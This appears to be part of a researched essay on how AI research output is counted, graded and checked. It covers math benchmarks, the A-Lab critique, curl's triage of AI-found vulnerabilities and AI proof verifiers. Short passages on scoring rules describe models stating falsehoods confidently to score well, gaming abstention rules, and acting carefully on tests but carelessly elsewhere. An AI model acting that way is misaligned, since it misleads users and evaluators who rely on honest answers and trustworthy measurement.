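For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes their test of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses", which are programs that call publicly available models many times and combine their work. Each system got one try at each problem, with no human help and a 24-hour limit for the run. Two or three specialists then refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. They rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

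The editors' decisions on the individual solutions add up to 17 passes out of 39.

| System | Passed | Returned | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Even with this careful design, the count was open to dispute. ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, so it scored 60% of problems attempted or 67% of answers returned. The organisers thought it plausible that it would have passed on the missing problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported the best system's score as "six or seven". Technical faults also corrupted Momus's run, according to its developers.

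Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. That figure measures what the four systems could do between them, if somebody can tell which answer to keep. No single system solved seven, and a user who picked one system at random would have got about four correct solutions on average.

A pass also didn't require a perfect or complete answer. Under the referees' instructions, a correct solution received at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations were. So solutions to Problem 2 passed even though they took their argument from a published paper without proper credit, in one case almost line by line. Problem 3 was to find the values of a probability p for which a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for some families of values and disproved it for every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The mathematicians who posed the problem had proved it only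 for p up to 10^−46, and they suspect that a full answer would be very hard. The referees found ProofCouncil's partial answer correct and new, and it passed.

Discarding answers on which graders disagree can change the measured success rate considerably. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a set of proofs with reliable verdicts by dropping one error-prone system and then keeping only the solutions on which the referees agreed. This left 16 proofs, of which 3 (19%) were correct. If the dropped system was Momus, as its results suggest, then 16 of the other three systems' 29 solutions (55%) had passed before the disputed ones were removed. The gap probably arose because referees often agreed that a solution was good enough but disagreed about whether it needed minor revisions. The filtered set is useful for testing verifiers, but its 19% is not an estimate of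 how often the systems succeed.

Ten problems is also a small sample. Six passes out of ten gives a 95% interval of 31% to 83%, and even that assumes the problems were drawn at random from a larger pool, which they were not. The organisers had first tried the candidate problems on several strong models with a 30-minute limit, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. The score therefore applies to problems that strong models had failed to solve quickly, and a mathematician's everyday questions may be easier. First Proof also does not test whether a system can find a question worth asking.

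In its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof began deducting points for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they can't solve it. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) also allowed problems with solutions of up to 12 pages, up from eight. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, queried directly, had solved seven. Every answer from the one system built on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, contained major errors.

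According to the announcement, ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, this is true only if its earlier score was seven, so the count seems to include the problem on which it returned nothing. Progress since June is still the best explanation for scores this high, but the amount of progress is uncertain because the problems, the incentives and the underlying models all changed at the same time.

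Later users of a benchmark can keep its problems but change who grades the answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a system called Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second batch. A model verified nine of these passes, and the tenth was a partial answer to Problem 3. First Proof's referees were not involved, and the human solutions have been public since June. Ansatz's ten out of ten and ProofCouncil's six out of ten are therefore scores on the same problems, graded in different ways.

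### FrontierMath Erdős: open problems on a fixed budget

First Proof uses only problems that somebody has already solved, which guarantees that every problem can be solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses open problems instead, without that guarantee. Bloom selected its 68 conjectures from 652 Erdős problems that were still open. He picked those he considered the hardest and most interesting, so that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so referees don't need to check the proof, but someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended conjecture.

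In the official run, each of five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

A third conjecture shows how much the budget rule matters. During the same run, Astra also disproved Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". Mathematically, this is among the project's most striking results. However, OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software metered its spending at an older model's prices and gave it nearly twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs, found that this solution had cost $405, and counted it as a failure because it was over budget.

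They then made many further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, including the official ones, it resolved five conjectures:

| Problem | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 |

Five of 68 is 7%, but this isn't a better estimate of what the official run measured. If a system has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, at least one of three attempts will succeed 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, of the time. Counting a problem as solved after any success therefore gives a higher figure the more attempts the system makes.

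Counting every attempt also raises the cost per conjecture resolved. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture resolved, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each conjecture resolved. Much of that money was spent on 172 completed attempts that failed to resolve any of 56 other conjectures.

Astra's two successes in the official run, against none for the other models, are weak evidence on their own that it is the better model. But in repeated attempts, Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 on all ten attempts it made at them, so its two official successes are unlikely to be luck. The other models had only one attempt at each conjecture, so nobody knows how they would have done with more.

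Bloom deliberately chose difficult problems for this list, so a score of 3% is a poor guide to how models would do on Erdős problems in general. The score may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if Lean's library lacks the standard results the argument needs. The 68 entries aren't fully independent. Three are alternative answers to a single question about colouring the plane, and seven concern one type of number set, so one new idea might settle several at once.

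GPT-6 Astra solved 70% of the problems in First Proof's third batch. A pre-release version of the same model solved 3% in the official run of FrontierMath Erdős. Most of the difference comes from the problems and from what counts as an answer. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research* that accuracy on a benchmark and a claim to have settled an open question are different achievements and shouldn't be measured on the same scale.

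### AlphaProof Nexus and the unit of counting

Even when the list of problems is fixed, it can be unclear what counts as one item. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that searches for proofs in Lean, on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures, an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%. Lean checked the proofs and the team ran the whole set, so neither careless grading nor a choice of favourable problems affected this figure.

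The 353 are statements, however, and one problem can have several, such as its separate parts or weaker and stronger variants. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Bloom's website now also marks a fifth as solved, though that depends on which meaning of "density" is used. The remaining two are still open, because the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

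So the result is nine, seven, five or four, depending on the unit. The count of four problems should be divided by the number of distinct problems, which is smaller than the number of statements (353) because some statements are parts of the same problem.

The figure also depends on the choice of problems. Volunteers had written these statements in Lean for their own reasons, and nobody had selected them for difficulty or interest. The agent's 2.5% is close to Astra's 3% on Bloom's list by coincidence, and the similarity doesn't show that the two systems are equally capable.

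### The A-Lab: 41 of 58

The count of successes can also be wrong even when the number of attempts is known, as a case from chemistry shows. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The reported success rate was 71%, with failures included in the total.

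In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Leeman and colleagues examined each claimed product and concluded that none was a new material. Their first main objection was that the automated analysis of X-ray patterns, which the laboratory used to identify its products, was not reliable enough. Their second was that the computer predictions assumed that each element occupies its own fixed places in the crystal, although elements in real materials often share places. Many of the supposedly new compounds were therefore probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

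The critique accepts the 58 but disputes the later steps in the chain, namely whether the laboratory had made the compound it named and whether that compound was new. The 41 should not be cited as a count of new materials. The laboratory may still have been good at carrying out syntheses without human help, but that success should be counted separately.

### When only the successes appear

Most announcements of AI results don't say how many problems the system attempted. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says of the usual practice, "Successes are announced and failures are not." He also complains that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Feng and colleagues followed his advice and reported their failures prominently. They point out that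 claims about AI speeding up science usually rest on the cases that worked and omit the hours people spent checking the ones that didn't.

Leaving out failures makes a system look more capable than it is. It also means readers cannot judge how far to trust the successes.

Suppose two laboratories each have a system that answers every problem, and each publishes whatever its verifier accepts. Both verifiers accept every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The first laboratory tries 100 problems and gets 50 right. Its verifier also accepts 5 of the 50 wrong answers, so the laboratory publishes 55 results, 91% of them correct. The second tries 1,000 harder problems and also gets 50 right. Its verifier accepts 95 of the 950 wrong answers, so the laboratory publishes 145 results, 34% of them correct. The second laboratory looks almost three times as productive to someone who sees only the publications.

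With the missing counts, a reader can undo the effect. If N is the number of problems attempted, A the number of answers accepted, t the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate, then the estimated number of correct answers is

R = (A − fN) / (t − f)

For the second laboratory this gives (145 − 100) / 0.9 = 50 correct results. The same 145 publications from only 200 attempts would imply about 139. In practice t and f are estimates, and the formula is very sensitive to f when N is large. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in its October release OpenAI claimed results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had posed. With that many failures, even a small false-accept rate could add a noticeable number of wrong results.

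Correcting for the choice of successes therefore takes more than a single total. A reader needs to know:

- how many problems the system attempted, who chose them, and whether they did so before seeing any results
- how many attempts each problem got, at what cost, and with what human help
- how many attempts ended in a blank, a technical failure or a rejection by the system's own verifier
- how many answers people or proof checkers graded, how they chose those answers, and how many remained ambiguous
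- how many answers were true, how many of those addressed the intended question in full or in part, and how many still appeared new after a search of the literature

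## When is a batch that contains errors still worth having?

A reader who has all of those counts still has to decide whether to use the results. A reading list is useful even if half its entries are irrelevant, because the reader can spot those at a glance. A table of drug doses is dangerous if 5% of its entries are wrong. The two cases differ in how much harm an error does and how much work it takes to find one. A simple model combines these two factors with the batch's precision.

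### Use it, check it or discard it

Let V be the value of a correct result to the person who uses it, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, c the cost of checking one result, and p the precision. Suppose for now that checks never err. There are then three things to do with an unverified result:

- Use it unchecked, which is worth pV − (1 − p)L on average.
- Check it and use it only if it is right, which is worth pV − c.
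- Discard it, which is worth 0.

Comparing the three options in pairs gives the break-even rules. Using results unchecked is better than discarding them when p is greater than L/(V + L). Checking them is better than using them unchecked when c is less than (1 − p)L, the average loss a check prevents. Checking them is better than discarding them when c is less than pV.

The batch of 100 results in the first section contained 60 that nobody had verified, and half of those 60 were right. Suppose a right result saves its user 10 hours, a wrong one wastes 30, and a check takes 2. On average, an unchecked result is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 hours, and a checked one is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 hours. The second row of the table shows the same calculation for a precision of 95%.

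| Precision of the 60 results | Use all unchecked | Check all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −600 hours | +180 hours |
| 95% | +480 hours | +450 hours |

With these figures, it is best to discard results if precision is below 20%, check them if it is between 20% and about 93%, and use them unchecked if it is higher. Under the first rule, unchecked use breaks even at 75% precision, but that threshold matters only if checking is impossible or if a check takes more than 7.5 hours, in which case checking is never the best option.

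The model also helps with a question from the first section, whether the publisher of that batch should withhold the 60 unverified results. The 40 verified ones are worth 400 hours. Someone who uses all 100 without checking any more of them loses 200 hours overall. Withholding the unverified results therefore protects careless readers from a large loss, but it also deprives careful readers of the 180 hours they could have gained by checking.

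c is the number people most often leave out. The estimate of six months' work per Kosmos run does not subtract c, and Feng and colleagues complain that accounts of AI speeding up science usually omit it.

### When the assumptions fail

Real checks are sometimes wrong. If a verifier's true-accept rate is a and its false-accept rate is f, checking is worth apV − f(1 − p)L − c per result. With a at 90% and f at 10%, the 60 results at 50% precision are worth 60 hours, compared with 180 if the checks made no errors. If f is 20%, they are worth −30 hours, because using the accepted results gains 90 hours but checking takes 120. It would then be better to discard all 60 without checking, even though 82% of the accepted results would be correct, which is above the 75% break-even point.

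Errors can also spread to later work, which raises L. At 95% precision, checking is better once L exceeds 40 hours, not far above the 30 in the example. If ten later projects build on each result, a wrong one could waste 300 hours. A right one might then be worth 100 hours, so the break-even precision for unchecked use stays at 75%. But checking is now better, at 93 hours per result against 80 without checking, because one check protects all ten projects.

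The value of right results may also be very uneven. Suppose that each of 60 results has a 1% chance of being right, and that a right one is worth 1,000 hours. Checking all of them takes 120 hours and gains 600 on average, so the batch is worth checking despite its low precision. But the chance that all 60 are wrong is 0.99^60, or about 55%, so someone who judged the system by one such batch would more often than not conclude, wrongly, that it was useless. For the same reason, a laboratory's one famous success is weak evidence of what the next batch will contain.

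Finally, the person who checks may not be the person who benefits. In the example with 50% precision, the users of the 30 right results gain 300 hours and the checkers lose 120, for a net gain of 180 hours. If the checkers are unpaid volunteers, they have good reason to stop, even though the batch is worth having overall. A publisher who bears neither the burden of checking nor the consequences of errors has an incentive to release everything.

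### Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers

The same trade-off applies to a model deciding whether to answer a question. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This amounts to setting L to zero, so guessing is worthwhile however small the chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such tests are a major reason models still state falsehoods confidently, because developers optimise models to do well on them. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer that included a falsehood.

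They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. It is the same break-even rule as before. With V = 1 and L = t/(1 − t), the expression L/(V + L) simplifies to t. A user who loses three times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one therefore needs a threshold of 75%, with a penalty of 3 points. (The paper's text gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which seems to be a slip. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.)

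Earlier tests had also used penalties, but Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that often declines to answer will score better than one that rarely does under some penalties and worse under others. With a stated threshold, one model could score best at every threshold. They also want the rule added to mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software patches, because a few specialised tests would have little influence while many others reward guessing.

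Some current benchmarks penalise errors, as First Proof's third batch did. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a legal benchmark run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that none of the benchmarks it examined rewarded abstaining. It also points out that if an answer key is wrong or a question is ambiguous, these benchmarks cannot distinguish a model that sensibly declines to answer from one that fails.

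The clearest evidence on how penalties change rankings comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in 42 subjects, taken without web access. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defines the main score as the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1 point, and the implied threshold is 50%, since a set of answers scores above zero only if more than half are right. In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly but had the highest net score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

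Scores have risen a great deal since then, but accuracy and net score still produce different rankings. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but came third on net score, behind Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. The published figures are enough to estimate how the first two of these would score under other penalties:

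| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 68 | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 59 | 54 | about 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon would tie at a penalty of roughly half a point. A user for whom errors do little harm should prefer Claude Fable 5.1, and one for whom they do serious harm should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon by a wide margin. The last column is only a rough guide, since a model that knew it faced a penalty of 3 might answer fewer questions. Avoiding wrong answers also doesn't guarantee a high net score. Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer on only 4% of the questions it failed to get right, the lowest rate on the board, but it was not among the top three on net score.

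Such scores can overrate models that decline to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have placed fourth in their first results. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who directs product management for the company's Granite models, says that a model that always answers "I don't know" isn't very useful. The value model has the same weakness, because it assigns no loss to a missing answer. If someone who gets no answer needs s hours to find one elsewhere, the break-even precision for unchecked use falls to (L − s)/(V + L). With V = 10, L = 30 and s = 10, it falls from 75% to 50%.

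Gutschick (2026), in *AI is designed to hallucinate*, a short summary of a news report in *Science*, relays two further objections. Hao Peng of the University of Illinois expects that even models trained to say "I don't know" would game the system. That is less of a worry if the confidence threshold is stated, because a model then maximises its score by answering exactly when its confidence is high enough. A model could still learn to be careful on tests and careless elsewhere. The second objection is that users may leave a model that admits ignorance for one that gives a definite wrong answer, which no scoring rule can prevent.

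Kalai and colleagues also list limitations of their rule. The penalty ought to reflect the harm an error would do, but that harm varies between users, so any threshold on a general test is partly arbitrary. The rule also treats all wrong answers alike, so a long answer with one false statement scores the same as one with twenty. It helps only if a model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right, which is a separate problem.

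### More code, and more of it to review

Software development provides the best evidence on what happens when output grows faster than the capacity to check it. Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the program.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and accounted for general trends by using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with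 experience. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. The additional pull requests were larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Much of the burden fell on reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, automated review came to cover more than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. In the model's terms, the company moved some of its output from "check" towards "use unchecked", or at least towards a check that takes less effort and has an unknown false-accept rate.

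So far, this does not seem to have raised the error rate. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. That is decent evidence that the additional work was worth having. However, a flat rate on twice the volume still means about twice as many reversals, and reversals only reflect problems that somebody noticed. The company was an unusually favourable case, with no limit on AI tool spending, and He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

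A count of merged changes also doesn't measure what the changes are worth. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to code) by 40%, interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

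The increase was much smaller at later stages of development. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, developers who used AI started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases than those who didn't. With commits up 180% and releases up 30%, each release now involves more than twice as many commits. Some of the extra commits may have been experiments or smaller steps, so they were not necessarily wrong. But most of the extra activity did not become software that anyone could use, and the study found more new apps in four app marketplaces but no increase in total usage.

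Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This means, roughly, that if human effort became 10% more expensive relative to AI, developers would increase their ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%. So more AI output is of limited use without more people to decide what to build, review the output and prepare it for release.

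Other evidence points to a heavier load on reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people about AI-written pull requests, 77.8% reported that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Self-reports can exaggerate, but these agree with the company's records.

It is harder to tell whether reviewers give AI-written code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a change in public AI projects on GitHub. The rate was about 80% for changes without signs of AI use and typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with them. Weighting the figures by contributor removed this gap, so a few prolific contributors probably explain most of it. The rate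 fell below 30% for "fleet operators", the study's most heavily automated group. But that group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so AI can't account for the whole difference.

### Research that works but doesn't answer the question

A result can pass every technical check and still have no value. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote those papers graded the output. The agents had done all the engineering without human help but had made no substantial progress on either question.

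A benchmark that scored only whether the code ran would have counted these runs as successes. The graders in this study were close to ideal checkers because they had already spent months on the same questions. Nobody has that advantage on a new question, so c would be much higher. The study covers only two papers, though, and more capable models have appeared since it came out in July 2026.

### Sorting AI-found security reports

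The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have published unusually detailed accounts of the burden of handling AI-found problems. Curl has more than twenty billion installations, so a real vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) matters a great deal. In February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because it was receiving so many worthless ones, many of them AI-generated.

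The reports then improved. By April, junk was no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, put the share of reports that were real vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at or above the level before AI. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, so the maintainers had more work despite the higher precision.

In November 2026, OSS-Scanner, a service with which Anthropic scans open-source software, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported how the maintainers sorted them:

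| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real problem counts. Part of the difference comes from curl's standards, since the project had recently decided to treat the least likely dangers as ordinary bugs. If the maintainers valued only vulnerabilities, checking the reports would be worthwhile only if finding one was worth more than the effort of nine checks. They rated all five vulnerabilities as low in severity. The ordinary bugs add some value, but Stenberg notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into.

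This case also shows two drawbacks that the simple model leaves out. First, somebody has to fix the problem that a correct report identifies. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but most fixes took human effort, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. Second, acting on a wrong report can do harm. The one completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

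The share of reported issues that prove to be vulnerabilities varies considerably between batches. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scanned curl and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers accepted one (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, probably using OpenAI's models, reviewed curl for a week and reported 22 issues. According to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the project was treating one of those as a confirmed vulnerability.

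Anthropic (2026) reported on a public dashboard that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings in open-source software by 2 November and judged 94.2% of them valid. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "valid" includes duplicates of known problems and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the figure is closer in meaning to curl's 91% than to curl's 11%. It also can't be applied to all 37,966 candidate findings, because Anthropic gives priority to the ones that look most severe.

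| Stage in Anthropic's programme | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers, without the firms' review, so the stages don't form a single chain. Maintainers had patched about 12% of everything reported. That share will probably rise, because patches take time, but a finding protects nobody until someone fixes the vulnerability. Anthropic says human triage limits how many vulnerabilities it can disclose, so generating more candidates would add little for now.

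The number of reports curl can handle also depends on how much work its maintainers can take on. Willison's *The pressure* (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing in May that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, that he was working more than ever, and that his wife had for the first time expressed concern about his hours. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg explains that since 26 October the project has required people to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly instead of in its private tracker. One purpose is to let outsiders help assess and fix them, which spreads the work of checking over more people. Stenberg has also written that if the scanner's findings remain this trivial, it would be reasonable for curl to reconsider taking part.

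## How well can AI models check AI output?

Curl's maintainers and the firms that review Anthropic's findings check reports by hand, so their time limits how much they can check. A language model can do similar work much faster. Liu (2026) estimates in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that OSVerify, a proof-checking program he helped develop, takes one to five hours to check a paper or proof. At that speed, c, the cost of checking in the previous section's value model, is close to zero. The main worry is then the checker's own mistakes, which its true-accept and false-accept rates describe.

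### What a verifier does to precision

Let p be the precision of a batch before checking, TA the verifier's true-accept rate and FA its false-accept rate. A share p·TA of all the results is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)·FA is wrong and accepted. Therefore

precision after filtering = p·TA / (p·TA + (1 − p)·FA)

Of the 60 unverified results from the first section, 30 are right. A verifier with TA = 0.9 and FA = 0.2 would accept 27 of the right results and 6 of the wrong ones, so 82% of the 33 accepted results would be right. If only 6 of the 60 had been right (p = 0.1), the same verifier would have accepted about 5 right results and 11 wrong ones, for a precision of 33%.

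Filtering multiplies the odds that a result is right by TA/FA, which is 4.5 here. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4.5 to 1, but odds of 1 to 9 become only 1 to 2. On hard problems, precision therefore depends mainly on the false-accept rate. Reaching 90% precision from p = 0.1 would take a ratio of 81, so with TA at 0.9 the verifier could accept only about 1% of wrong results. Raising TA to 1 without lowering FA would increase precision only from 33% to 36%.

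A poor result after filtering therefore doesn't prove that the verifier is poor. Mathematicians graded 200 answers that Aletheia's verifier had accepted, and found 68.5% of them flawed. The published counts are consistent with both a respectable verifier and one that is barely better than chance. Suppose that Aletheia answered every problem, which gives 688 answers after excluding the 12 ambiguous cases. If 70 of those answers were right, the verifier accepted 90% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. If 210 were right, it accepted 30% of the right answers and 29% of the wrong ones.

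### Single judges, votes and step-by-step checks

In the simplest design, one model reads the problem and the finished answer and returns a verdict. Because it sees the whole argument, it can detect an answer to the wrong question or a conclusion that doesn't follow. However, it has to find any flaw in a long text in a single pass, and its verdict may change from one run to the next. A writer for Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results that OpenAI released in October, and the model called it "a serious hallucination". Readers can't tell how much weight to give that verdict without knowing how often the model rejects sound proofs.

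Voting deals with verdicts that change from one run to the next. The same model judges the answer many times independently, and the system rejects the answer if the share of negative votes reaches a threshold. Rejecting an answer on one negative vote out of 16 discards too many correct answers, while requiring all 16 to be negative lets most wrong answers through. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the unanimous rule with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. The rule caught only about 20% of the wrong solutions.

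More votes help only up to a point. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 judges with TA = 0.9 and FA = 0.2 would accept fewer than 0.5% of wrong answers. But when Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes from 16 to 64 and allowed the system to reject at most 5% of correct solutions, the share of wrong Putnam solutions it caught stayed at about 40%. The model evidently misjudges some solutions repeatedly, and voting can't correct that.

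A step-level verifier splits an argument into steps and checks whether each one follows from what came before. It can locate the exact step where a proof fails. A missing case is harder for it to catch because no written step is wrong, and it may reject a valid step that it reads without context. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a test on 21 proofs, in which the verifier rejected all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones. According to the paper, models often mistake a field's unstated conventions for flaws, which would explain such false alarms. With only ten invalid proofs in the test, the true false-accept rate could be as high as 26%.

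Some systems look for errors instead of giving a verdict. In May 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* introduced SPOT, a benchmark that tests whether models can find errors in scientific papers. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its error reports were correct. Those models are long out of date, but it is still useful to know that each one rarely found the same error twice in eight runs. Pooling many runs would therefore catch more errors. At that precision, though, it would also produce about 15 false reports for each true one, and the true ones would have to be separated out.

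### Alleging errors, then testing the allegations

OSVerify separates finding possible errors from testing them, because Nie and colleagues assume that testing a specific allegation is easier than finding an error.

1. It splits the solution into two parts and each part into two again, unless a part is too small to split.
2. For the whole solution and for each part, a model lists possible errors. It must quote the passage, explain what is wrong, and say how the error would defeat the solution. It always has the full solution available, so that it doesn't object to something that another part explains.
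3. A second call to a model takes one allegation at a time and labels it "not real", "minor" or "substantial". The program repeats this 16 times for each allegation.
4. The solution's score is the share of "substantial" votes for its most damaging allegation. The program rejects the solution if this score reaches a threshold.

The table shows the share of wrong solutions that each method rejected with gpt-oss-120b when allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct ones. For the last column, Nie and colleagues also trained the model that tests the allegations.

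| Solutions to | Single judge | Vote of 16 | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam problems | 0% | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 54% | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| First Proof problems | 0% | 36% | 58% | 62% |

The zeros slightly understate the single judge's ability. It rejected more than 5% of the correct solutions, so it could stay within the 5% limit only by accepting everything. With a limit of 10%, it caught 43% of the wrong solutions to First Proof problems. OSVerify also beat voting when both ran on GPT-5-mini, though its lead on Hard2Verify was small (86% to 83%).

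Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions on which they measured the results, which tends to make a method look better than it is. They therefore ran a second test on the Putnam problems, with thresholds chosen on 100 other correct solutions. With the thresholds set to reject at most 5% of correct solutions, OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones, while voting rejected none. The advantage does not come just from using more computing power. With about 128,000 tokens (pieces of words) per solution, voting caught 41% of the wrong Putnam solutions and OSVerify caught 86%.

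OSVerify is still a weak filter for research-level proofs. It accepted 42% of the wrong solutions to First Proof problems. If 10% of the results in a batch are right, the formula gives a precision of about 20% after OSVerify, compared with 14% after voting. An expert would have to read about five accepted results to find one that is right, instead of seven after voting or ten without a filter.

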